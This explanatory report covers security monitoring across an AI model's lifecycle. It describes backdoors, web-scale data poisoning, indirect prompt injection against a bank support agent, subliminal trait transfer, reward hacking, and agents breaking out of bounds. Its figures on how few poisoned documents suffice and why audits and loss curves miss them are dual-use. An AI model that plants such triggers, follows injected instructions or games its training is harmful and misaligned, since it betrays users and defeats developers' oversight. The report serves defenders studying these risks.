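# Security monitoring across the AI model lifecycle, from data ingestion to deployment

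## How AI models are built and run, and what risk analysis assumes

Security monitoring of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means collecting records of what happens to a model and its data, and checking them for signs of tampering, leakage or unwanted behaviour. Security teams have long monitored ordinary computer networks in the same way. They have more to cover with an AI model, because much of what determines its behaviour happens months before anyone uses it, often on another company's machines and with data that strangers may have written.

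*Telemetry* is the set of records that a system produces automatically while it runs: logs of events, metrics such as processor load, and traces that follow a single request through several programs. *Visibility* is how much someone can establish about what happens to a model and its data from the records they have a right to read. The right to read matters because a company that rents a model from a supplier may hold its own logs but have no access to the supplier's.

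*Risk analysis* addresses the same problem through periodic assessments, done mostly on paper, in which people list threats to a described system and rate their likelihood and impact. Monitoring and risk analysis depend on each other but fail in different places, and understanding where requires knowing how a model is built.

### From raw data to a working model

Work on a language model starts with *ingestion*, in which developers gather text, code or images from the web, purchased collections and their own files, then filter, label and store the material. The next stage is *pretraining*. The model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training software feeds it a passage, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The resulting weights determine how the model responds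 to any input. Engineers don't write the weights themselves and can't read them as they would read a program. The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*. Developers can resume training from a checkpoint after a crash, or compare checkpoints later to find out when something changed.

*Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It costs far less than pretraining, so a firm that could never afford to pretrain a model can still fine-tune an *open-weight* one, whose developer has published the weights for download. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, and human raters or an automatic test, such as checking whether code runs, grade the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can reinforce behaviour that earns a high score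 without doing what the task's designers wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Developers then *evaluate* the model by testing what it can do and how it behaves under misuse. They return to training if the results are poor, so *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the policy institute RAND, shows pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation in one box with arrows running among them.

In *deployment*, the operator loads the weights onto servers, wraps them in ordinary software and lets people or other programs send requests. A chatbot only returns text, so the immediate harm it can do is limited to what it writes. An *agent* takes a series of actions through tools such as a browser, a shell or a database, so it can also delete a table or send someone's bank statement to a stranger. It may write out its reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before it acts.

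Operators often collect users' conversations, ratings and corrections from deployed models and use them in the next round of training. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, says developers need to verify and validate a model again each time they add new data or user feedback to it, and need to protect that feedback to the same standard as training data.

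Each of these stages handles files, and the basic tool for keeping track of them is the *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. In a *digital signature*, the signer uses a secret key to bind the hash to a name, and anyone with the matching public key can check who approved the file and whether it has changed since. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries, describes a limit of both tools. A match proves that a copy agrees with what the source published, but it doesn't show whether someone changed the file before publication, for example by planting data in it.

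Telemetry from a running model raises the different problem of picking out the bad cases. Two numbers describe how well a detector does this. The *true positive rate* is the share of bad cases it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a model handles 10,000 conversations, ten of them bad. If a detector flags nine of the bad conversations and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, its true positive rate is 90 per cent and its false positive rate is about 1 per cent. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector can catch every bad case by flagging everything.

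### How a risk analysis works

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the method for federal agencies in four steps: prepare, conduct, communicate and maintain. Analysts first settle the purpose and scope, the assumptions, the sources of information and the scales they will use. In the second step, they identify threat sources, which range from hostile attackers to human error, equipment failure and natural disaster, and the events that each source could set off. They also look for *vulnerabilities*, which are weaknesses that such an event could exploit, and for standing conditions that raise or lower the danger. NIST's example of a condition that lowers it is a machine with no network connection. They then rate likelihood and impact and combine the two into a level of risk.

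Analysts first estimate how likely it is that someone will start a threat event, then how likely the event is to do harm once started, and combine the two into an overall rating. Ratings may be verbal, from very low to very high, or numerical, from 0 to 100. NIST lets each organisation choose how to combine the two likelihoods, as long as it makes the rule explicit. It may use the larger, the smaller, a weighted average or just one of them. NIST acknowledges that assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement" and warns that the starting point can bias the result. For example, a team that starts from a list of attackers may miss a risk it would have caught by starting from a list of valuable assets.

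*Threat modelling* is narrower, and software teams apply it to a particular design. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice*, a chapter in the developer guide of a software-security community, bases it on four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram, in which shapes represent programs, data stores and people, and arrows represent the data that moves among them. They then mark the *trust boundaries*, where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Teams mark these boundaries because, as Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* explains, a system may need to treat data that crosses one as untrusted, and check it or stop it there.

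For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft. UC Davis lists the six categories for its own developers as spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The approach can also cover AI, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* includes machine learning models and training data among the assets a design team should list before it starts.

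### A bank's support agent

Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on several years of customer support tickets, and deploys it as an agent that reads new tickets, looks up accounts and sends replies. Its security team draws the diagram, puts customers outside the trust boundary, and writes a risk register that might include these three entries:

| Threat event | Weakness | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Response |
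|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The downloaded model contains a *backdoor*, behaviour that it shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input | The bank did not train the model and cannot read its weights | Low | High | Low | Use a reputable publisher; compare the file's hash with the published one; test before use |
| The fine-tuned model repeats one customer's details to another | Old tickets contain names and account numbers | Moderate | High | Moderate | Strip personal details from tickets before fine-tuning |
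| Text in a customer's message steers the agent into sending account data to a stranger | The agent reads customers' text and can open accounts | Low | High | Low | Limit which accounts the agent can open; block unknown recipients |

The bank sets the level of risk at the lower of likelihood and impact. The register is sensible and most of its responses are worth having, but the third line's "low" depends on how the team combined two likelihood ratings. Anyone can write to customer support, so the team rated the likelihood of an attempt as high. It trusts its filters, so it rated the likelihood of success as low, and it used the lower rating as the overall likelihood. NIST equally allows using the higher rating, which would make both the overall likelihood and the risk high. The line would then move from the bottom of the list to the top, even though nothing about the bank had changed. Counting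 how many messages last month contained such an attempt, and how often the agent acted on one, would settle the rating, but those counts can come only from the telemetry of a running agent.

The backdoor entry in the register is incomplete in a different way. It records a plan to compare hashes, but it cannot record which file the server loaded this morning or whether an engineer swapped in another version during an outage. The entry for leaked details doesn't show which tickets the stripping program failed to clean, which of several checkpoints went into service, or what the model has since output to users. If the agent does send account data to a stranger, the bank will want to know which accounts it opened that afternoon, at whose request, and where each answer went. Security teams call data leaving a network or computing environment *egress*, and a register can list it as a risk without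 recording any instance of it.

These facts are missing because a register describes kinds of events before they happen, not because the analysts were careless. A better register would name the log that should hold each fact ("record the model file's hash at every start"), but it still could not contain the value. A backdoor in the downloaded model is a different kind of gap because it is already present on the day of the download. Neither the register nor the bank's logs will reveal it as long as nobody sends the trigger. Only tests on the model itself might detect it, and their ability to do so is limited.

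### Assumptions that models strain

Risk analysis developed around conventional software, and some of its assumptions were never quite true even for that. They are much less true for AI models.

The assumption that behaviour follows from reviewed code fails for language models, because their code is ordinary software and can be identical for a sound model and a corrupted one. Models "learn their decision logic from data", as NSA and its partners put it, so anyone who can tamper with the training data can change how the system decides. Planting training data for this purpose is called *data poisoning*, and it leaves the code untouched. In guidance published by NCSC-NZ, allied agencies also warn that attackers hide malicious programs in the packaged files used to share models. Code review is still useful because conventional inspection catches some of these programs.

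If analysts have identified no vulnerability behind a threat event, NIST tells them to treat harm from it as very unlikely and to set it aside for the current round of risk analysis, though they may keep it on a separate list for later rounds. This is a reasonable way to save effort on a program that people can read, but much less so for model weights, because we would expect a search to find nothing even if the weights contained a well-made backdoor. NCSC-NZ says that a backdoored model performs normally until its trigger appears, and that the modification can be hard to detect before testing.

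A diagram with trust boundaries also assumes that data is separate from instructions. The arrow from customer to agent carries "ticket text", which the bank plans to check at the boundary. The same assumption fails in SQL injection, where someone types database commands into a form field and a badly written program executes them. Engineers largely fixed that by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model takes in everything as one stream of text. Developers can mark which words come from the bank and which from the customer, and can train the model to respect the marks, but the separation is then a learned tendency, not an enforced rule. When a model treats part of its data as an instruction, security people call it *indirect prompt injection*, which NCSC-NZ lists among the uses of poisoned data. The bank cannot simply block free text from customers,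 because the agent is there to read it. An attacker could therefore give the agent instructions through the ticket text or anything else it reads, such as an attachment or a web page.

The third assumption is that the system stays as described. Existing guidance already recognises that it may not. NIST calls the validity of any assessment "bounded in time" and wants analysts to update it from monitoring. OWASP recommends modelling each new feature as it arrives rather than a whole existing application at once, partly because a model of the whole application would probably be out of date on completion. Both remedies rely on somebody noticing a change. When the bank fine-tunes its agent again on this quarter's tickets, the model may behave differently, but the system diagram stays the same, so a rule such as "review whenever the design changes" doesn't prompt a review. Behaviour can shift even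 when the bank changes nothing, because customers begin to ask about a new product or a merger changes what normal account activity looks like. This is *data drift*, a growing difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives.

### What the register does that logs cannot

The bank needs a risk analysis as well as logs, because it must decide which accounts its agent can open before the agent has run and produced any logs. The analysis can also include threats that nobody has seen yet, whereas telemetry only covers past events. NIST lets organisations consider only events that they or their peers have observed, or all possible events. For the most capable attackers, where evidence is thin, it describes a range of approaches to likelihood, from assuming that an attack is certain to happen eventually to assuming that attacks nobody has observed are unlikely. The second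 assumption makes the analysis much less useful because it discounts new threats.

Risk analysis also determines what an organisation logs. According to NIST, a risk assessment informs decisions about the required level of monitoring, and the next assessment draws on security logs, incident reports and monitoring results. In principle, monitoring and risk analysis correct each other, but an organisation logs only what its analysts thought of. If the bank's diagram leaves out the agent's ability to open links in a ticket, nobody will log those visits. A year later, the analysts will look for incidents of that kind, find none on record, and feel justified in rating the threat low.

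### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to spell out what they expect, in advice that does not bind private firms. On 22 May 2025, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), announced a data security sheet that CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The sheet adopts six lifecycle stages from NIST, from "Plan & Design" to "Operate & Monitor", and covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift.

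NSA and its partners make ten recommendations, three of which produce records that someone can check later: logging where data came from and how it moves through the system in a signed, append-only ledger; verifying hashes when storing and moving data; and signing datasets and every revision, including data for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Six more restrict who can reach the data or what they could learn from it: trusted computing infrastructure, classification with access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy-preserving techniques and secure deletion. The tenth is to keep conducting risk assessments. Monitoring a deployed model's inputs and outputs is not among the ten, but they suggest it later in the document as a remedy for drift.

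The agencies also offer a rule of thumb there for telling drift from attack. Gradual change more likely means drift, while abrupt, dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model. The rule is reasonable for deciding what to investigate first, but it is poor grounds for ruling out an attack, since an attacker who knows it can make changes gradually.

Australia's agency first published the supply-chain guidance on 16 October 2025 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025), then revised and expanded it with seven partner agencies (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). NCSC-NZ dates the new version 6 March 2026. The guidance divides an AI system into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. For most of the risks, it includes a "key question" for the supplier, such as how to verify that a saved model is free of compromise.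 It also states that effective risk management requires "full visibility" of AI systems and their supply chain. In context, this means knowing what a system consists of, because the steps listed are to identify suppliers, ask about their controls, and keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the system's datasets, models, software and licences. The guidance covers the system's behaviour under a separate heading, where NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend ongoing monitoring of inputs and outputs to catch prompt injection, sensitive information in answers, and outliers that could point to a backdoor.

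The same agencies say that preventing data risks is often more effective than detecting them, which is a good reason not to expect too much of monitoring. They also ask for risk analysis, with threat modelling and initial and ongoing assessments. On 1 May 2026, US, Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies published a separate guide for systems like the bank's, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

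A RAND table shows most clearly how monitoring is spread across the lifecycle. It sets 15 families of security controls against four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. Eleven families are ticked in all four. These are the rows relevant to monitoring.

| Control family | Design | Develop | Deploy | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, auditing and observability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
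| Output monitoring and safety checks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Runtime monitoring is the only family of the 15 that first appears at deployment. Under the table's scheme, a developer logs training runs and checks the model's outputs, but live anomaly detection begins only when the model is in service. That timing is defensible for models that only produce text, because a model in development has no customers to harm. But a model trained as an agent with reinforcement learning already runs programs and calls tools during the "develop" phase, and in several incidents in 2026 the agents that broke out of bounds were still in training or under evaluation.

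## Data ingestion: what records and checks show before training

If a bank's AI support agent repeats a customer's account number, someone has to find out how the number got into the training data. By then the data may be a year old, and the only evidence is what staff recorded while collecting and cleaning it. The table lists the usual ingestion steps in order, with the record each can leave and a question staff can later use it to answer.

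| Step | What staff can record | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Address, supplier, date and licence of each item | Where did this passage come from, and who allowed us to use it? |
| Download | Time, size and outcome of each request | What did we ask for and never receive? |
| Hash | Fingerprint of each file | Is this the content that the list's maker saw? |
| Snapshot | A frozen, numbered copy of the collection | Exactly which data did this training run use? |
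| Deduplication | Which items matched and which one stayed | How often did the model see this text, and did test questions slip in? |
| Scans for secrets and personal data | Matches by type and place, and what staff did about them | Could the model have learned this password or address? |
| Quality filters | Rule, version, threshold and items removed | What did we throw away, and why? |
| Access log | Accounts that read, changed or copied the data | Who could have planted this, and who has a copy? |

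Companies often don't disclose what they trained their models on, so measured examples of what these steps catch and miss come mostly from public datasets. One of the largest is CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers released in April 2023 for training image models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) audits the dataset and retraces how its curators built it. They started from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, and extracted each image's address and caption. After removing duplicates, they tried to download every image and got 16.8 billion. They then ran filters to discard sexual and otherwise unsuitable material, used a face detector to mark faces, and removed images that also appeared in their test sets.

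The steps after the download removed about four billion pairs, nearly a quarter of the total. Without a log of which filter removed each item, nobody can check afterwards whether the filters removed material that belonged in the dataset. Birhane and colleagues warned in 2021 that filters applied without attention to context are likely to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

### Why listed data changes before download

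CommonPool's curators published a table with each image's address, caption, size and hash, and a script that fetches the images from the original websites. They did not publish the images themselves, so two developers who use CommonPool a year apart may train on different images. When Hong and colleagues ran the script on a random sample in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links failed, about a fifth of them because the downloader lacked permission. A developer can at least use a download log to identify the missing items.

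Changed images are a more serious problem than missing ones. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies ten datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Maintainers distribute lists instead of images because storing images is expensive and republishing them raises privacy and copyright problems. The list is fixed, but the owner of each website can change what an address returns. Most changes are probably routine, such as resizing a photograph. But domain registrations also lapse, and the next owner of the name controls what later downloaders receive under the old caption.

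A hash can show that an image has changed if the maintainer computes it when first listing the image and the downloader checks the file against it. In the 2023 study, only two of the ten datasets came with hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two never checked them. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six more then added hashes using the standard SHA-256 method.

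Carlini and colleagues measured how much data a developer would lose by discarding every image that no longer matched its original hash. They had the original 2018 version of the Conceptual Captions dataset, which contained 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched the original hash. The developer would have lost two thirds of the dataset, including 1.8 million images that were still online. A hash cannot distinguish a resized photograph from a malicious replacement, because any change to the file produces a different hash. Perceptual hashes, which depend on how an image looks, tolerate resizing, but Carlini and colleagues advised against relying on them because an attacker can make a harmful image that still matches.

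A developer can make some use of the mismatches without discarding them all. Grouping them by website makes a site where every image changed in the same month stand out from the thousands of sites that each resized a few images.

A snapshot stores the content itself, so later changes to a website cannot affect the training run. It also records what a model was trained on, in case someone discovers a problem years later. LAION withdrew LAION-5B, another list of web images, in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a version without the detected links in August 2024. To check whether its own copy included those items, a developer needs a snapshot and not just the dataset's name.

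A snapshot also preserves whatever was on a page when it was taken. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism, but a snapshot taken before they do so keeps the vandalised text, and every later hash check on it will pass. Carlini and colleagues proposed delaying each snapshot's release so that the editors' corrections could be applied first. They estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from 50 to 90 per cent.

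### What scans of public datasets found

Secret scanners search for text that looks like a password or an *API key*, a string that one program uses to identify itself to another. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports a scan of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion web pages. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, makes the scanner and benefits from a large number, but Leon counted only the 11,908 candidates that worked when the software tried them on the services they belonged to.

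Those credentials appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in a thousand, because the same key often recurs across many sites. One key appeared 57,029 times. Deduplication would reduce how often such a key appears in the training data, but would not remove it. The title of Leon's report overstates the evidence, since the company scanned a public archive that DeepSeek and others draw on, and DeepSeek may have filtered its own copy before training.

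Even a late scan for credentials is worthwhile, because the owner can cancel a key but can't cancel personal data such as a date of birth. Truffle Security helped the affected services revoke several thousand keys.

Personal data is also harder to scan for than login credentials, because a match can't be confirmed by trying to log in. Hong and colleagues examined a random sample of 12.8 million items from CommonPool, a thousandth of the dataset, with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that searches text for names, numbers and other identifying details. Presidio flagged government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and in the text of about 2,800 images. Many of its detections were wrong, and some were just random strings of digits, so the researchers inspected flagged items by hand. They confirmed images of credit cards, driving licences, social security numbers, passports and birth certificates,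 including some that belonged to children.

The team checked résumés further, and the confirmed count was far lower than the raw one. A keyword search produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could be downloaded. The team inspected these and found 805 legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. For 168 of those, they found the same person online, with at least three matching details. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents, at 95 per cent confidence. The true number is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some résumés and some people whose documents were not matched may have no public profile.

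*DataComp* (2023), the curators' own paper, calls it "highly likely" that the dataset contains sensitive data and warns that the face detector could fail. In the curators' tests, the detector found about 90 per cent of faces. But CommonPool is so large that Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million faces went unmarked, and the download script blurs only marked faces. They also checked 139 pictures of people where the accompanying text gave a full name together with a religion, race or sexual orientation, and 20 had no face marked. A note in the file saying only "faces blurred" would mislead later readers, so it should also name the detector, its version and its miss rate.

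The last record in the table, the access log, is hard to reconstruct if nobody kept it. Inside a company, storage software can log each account that reads, changes or copies a dataset, which helps an investigator narrow down who could have inserted a batch of records. For a public dataset, outsiders may see only a download count. Hugging Face, the site that hosts CommonPool, showed 2.2 million downloads for the family of datasets it belongs to. That count doesn't show who holds a copy or what they trained on it, and deleting a passport from the list doesn't remove it from existing copies. Even a complete internal log starts when the data arrives, so it won't show that a stranger edited a web page a year earlier.

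### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reports experiments that contradict the assumption that larger training datasets are safer from poisoning. That assumption came from measuring poisoning as a percentage of the training data, since an attacker has to contribute more documents to a larger dataset to reach the same percentage.

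The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, for every weight. This is a common ratio, and it meant training the largest model on 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random, and for the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double the amount of clean data. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The planted backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning.

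The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, yet the backdoor worked about as well in both. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage the bank controls. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share.

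Planting 250 web pages may not be enough to corrupt a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones might need more examples. A different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean data alone. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived such training, but they tested only models of up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persist more readily in larger models, but they did not plant theirs during pretraining.

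The result does rule out the argument that a large enough collection will dilute a few hundred bad documents. An analyst therefore can't rely on dilution in a risk register, and someone has to find the documents.

### The odds of a random audit

Suppose an auditor reads documents chosen at random from a collection of N, of which k are poisoned. A single random document is poisoned with probability k/N and clean with probability 1 − k/N. If the auditor draws n documents independently, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − k/N)^n. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is therefore

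P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

With k = 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of N = 1 billion, one document in four million is poisoned. An auditor who samples n documents at random has a (1 − k/N)^n chance of drawing no poisoned ones. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one, n must be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − k/N), or about 12 million documents. At one minute per document, the audit would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work. An audit of 10,000 documents, which most teams would consider thorough, has about a one in 400 chance of including a poisoned document.

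The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned document they read. If they do so only half the time, k is in effect 125 and the audit needs 24 million documents. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may mistake a poisoned document for one of the web's many strange pages.

Software can read all billion documents, but it produces false positives. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would flag about a million of them. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, staff would have to review about 4,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one.

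Random sampling is much more practical for small collections. If 250 of the bank's 100,000 support tickets were poisoned, a random sample of 1,200 would include at least one with 95 per cent probability, and one person could read those in two or three days. For large collections, the source list can help by letting an auditor sample each new or unvetted supplier separately. Each sample is then drawn from fewer documents, and if the poisoned ones came from a single supplier, they make up a larger share of that supplier's documents than of the whole collection.

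### Traits that no single record contains

An auditor can recognise poison only if it is visible in some record. In several experiments, training data changed a model's behaviour even though each record looked harmless.

Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in July 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it only to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student in some set-ups names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning, although its training examples never mentioned them.

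Nief and colleagues found the effect strong but easily disrupted. They used 10,000 lists of numbers per experiment and a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the teacher's favourite was the wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent with the model's standard opening instruction present in both training and testing. The share was 12.9 per cent when the instruction was missing from the test. The effect also depended on *LoRA*, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. It was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

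Findings on these conditions differ. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect needs neither LoRA nor a teacher and student with the same initial weights, size or architecture. Its experiments used *base models*, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be chat assistants. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two families of chat models, Qwen and OLMo. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured cats, Qwen students named cats in 1.2 per cent of answers, compared with 2.0 per cent before. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can transfer between models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The difference between base and chat models may explain part of the disagreement. For now, a developer should treat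 data written by a model related to its own as the greater risk, without assuming that data from an unrelated model is safe.

The effect extends beyond preferences for animals, which don't matter much in themselves. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned an arbitrary mathematical mapping from 50,000 examples and then produced unrelated data for a student model. The student's answers accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's.

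Some treatments of the data weaken the effect. Shuffling the numbers in each reply or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, according to experiments cited in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier findings that the trait's transfer depends on a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens, and that hiding those positions from the student removes most of the transfer. The same paper cites a method that recovers the teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, however, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences that work on the data alone, including paraphrasing, against a related form of covert poisoning and found none that reliably removed the effect.

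For data that a model wrote, the source list should therefore record the model, its version and the instructions it received, as well as an address and a date. If a model was told to love cats and then wrote a list of numbers, nobody could find that instruction by reading the numbers. Signed lineage can protect such an entry from later alteration.

Narrow fine-tuning can also affect behaviour well outside its subject. In experiments that Betley and colleagues published in 2025, training on insecure code made models *misaligned* in general, meaning that they acted against their developers' intentions on matters unrelated to programming. In other experiments, training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona. A code scanner would flag the insecure programs as bad code, but its report would give no reason to expect trouble in ordinary conversation. The facts about Hitler might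 pass every filter, since any one of them could appear in an encyclopaedia. The bank's support tickets are also a narrow dataset, so its reviewers should ask what the tickets have in common as well as whether each one is acceptable.

### Asking what a dataset will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to answer that kind of question before training starts. They work with *preference data*, in which each prompt comes with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones, but the data doesn't record what made them better. If the chosen responses also happen to use more emoji, the model may learn to use more emoji.

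Their method runs the responses through a model and uses a *sparse autoencoder* to break the model's internal activity down into many separate features. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusing a request or writing about religion. The researchers group features that tend to appear together, and also group response pairs on similar topics. For each topic, they calculate how much more often a concept appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They then subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset, because chosen responses may be longer and so contain more of every concept. They keep differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data, and a person reads examples from the highest-ranked groups. The result is a hypothesis such as "on requests for harmless advice, this dataset rewards refusal".

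To test the hypotheses, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and compared the predicted changes in its responses with the actual ones. In the comparison by topic, the predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which looks for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. The researchers expected the lower figure because a single kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

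The method also revealed faults in Dolci. Some examples rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on safety tests than it had before this stage. Others taught it to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, to add links (almost always invented) on sensitive topics, and to recognise which published test a question came from. A model that recognises the test can score well without being more capable, so a developer who misses those examples at intake may misread the evaluation later.

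This is a better check than reading records one by one, but it would probably not find the 250 documents in a billion. They are 4,000 times rarer than the 0.1 per cent groups, where predictions were already weaker. The method also finds only concepts that the sparse autoencoder can pick out, and a list of numbers may not express any of these.

Knowing which behaviours a dataset will produce is also not enough to prevent them. The researchers tried to suppress four of the behaviours they had found. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Another of the four was writing fan fiction on objectionable themes, and training still strengthened it somewhat after they removed the matching examples from the preference data. They then searched the data from an earlier fine-tuning stage and found a much larger group of similar examples.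 A team can only do this search if it keeps the datasets from earlier stages.

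## Training runs: what can be watched while the model learns

Dataset checks end when training starts, and the developer then depends on records of the run itself. The training software computes *learning metrics*, such as the loss, at every step. The machines produce *infrastructure records* of jobs, accounts, stored checkpoints and network connections. Reinforcement learning also produces *transcripts*, which contain what the model wrote and did as it attempted each task. Engineers tend to watch the metrics most closely because a run that fails unnoticed for a day wastes a lot of expensive computing, but for a security team the metrics are usually the least informative of these records.

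### Loss and gradient size

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its *loss* on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 if p is 1, and 1.39 if p is 0.25. The software averages the loss over a *batch*, the group of documents it processes before each change to the weights. Developers often quote *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Its overall size indicates how large a correction the weights need for that batch.

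Loss and gradient size are good indicators of faults. A sudden jump in either can come from a corrupted file, a failing processor or steps that are too large. If the log also lists the documents in each batch, an engineer can look up those used just before the jump.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with perplexity and other evaluations as a common measure, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal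 code. Even without these problems, perplexity would measure only how well a model predicts text, which doesn't show whether the model will behave well.

For the same reason, a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nobody has planted anything. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model averaged about 1,700 tokens each, in a corpus of 260 billion. Suppose the software processes 2 million tokens per batch, spread over about 2,000 documents, and each poisoned token has a loss 8 higher than an ordinary one because it is gibberish. One poisoned document then raises the loss of its batch by

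1,700 × 8 / 2,000,000 ≈ 0.007

But documents vary in difficulty. If their average losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average for a batch of 2,000 documents typically varies by about 0.5/√2,000, or 0.011, by chance. The poisoned document's effect is smaller than this, and at most 250 of the run's 130,000 batches contain one.

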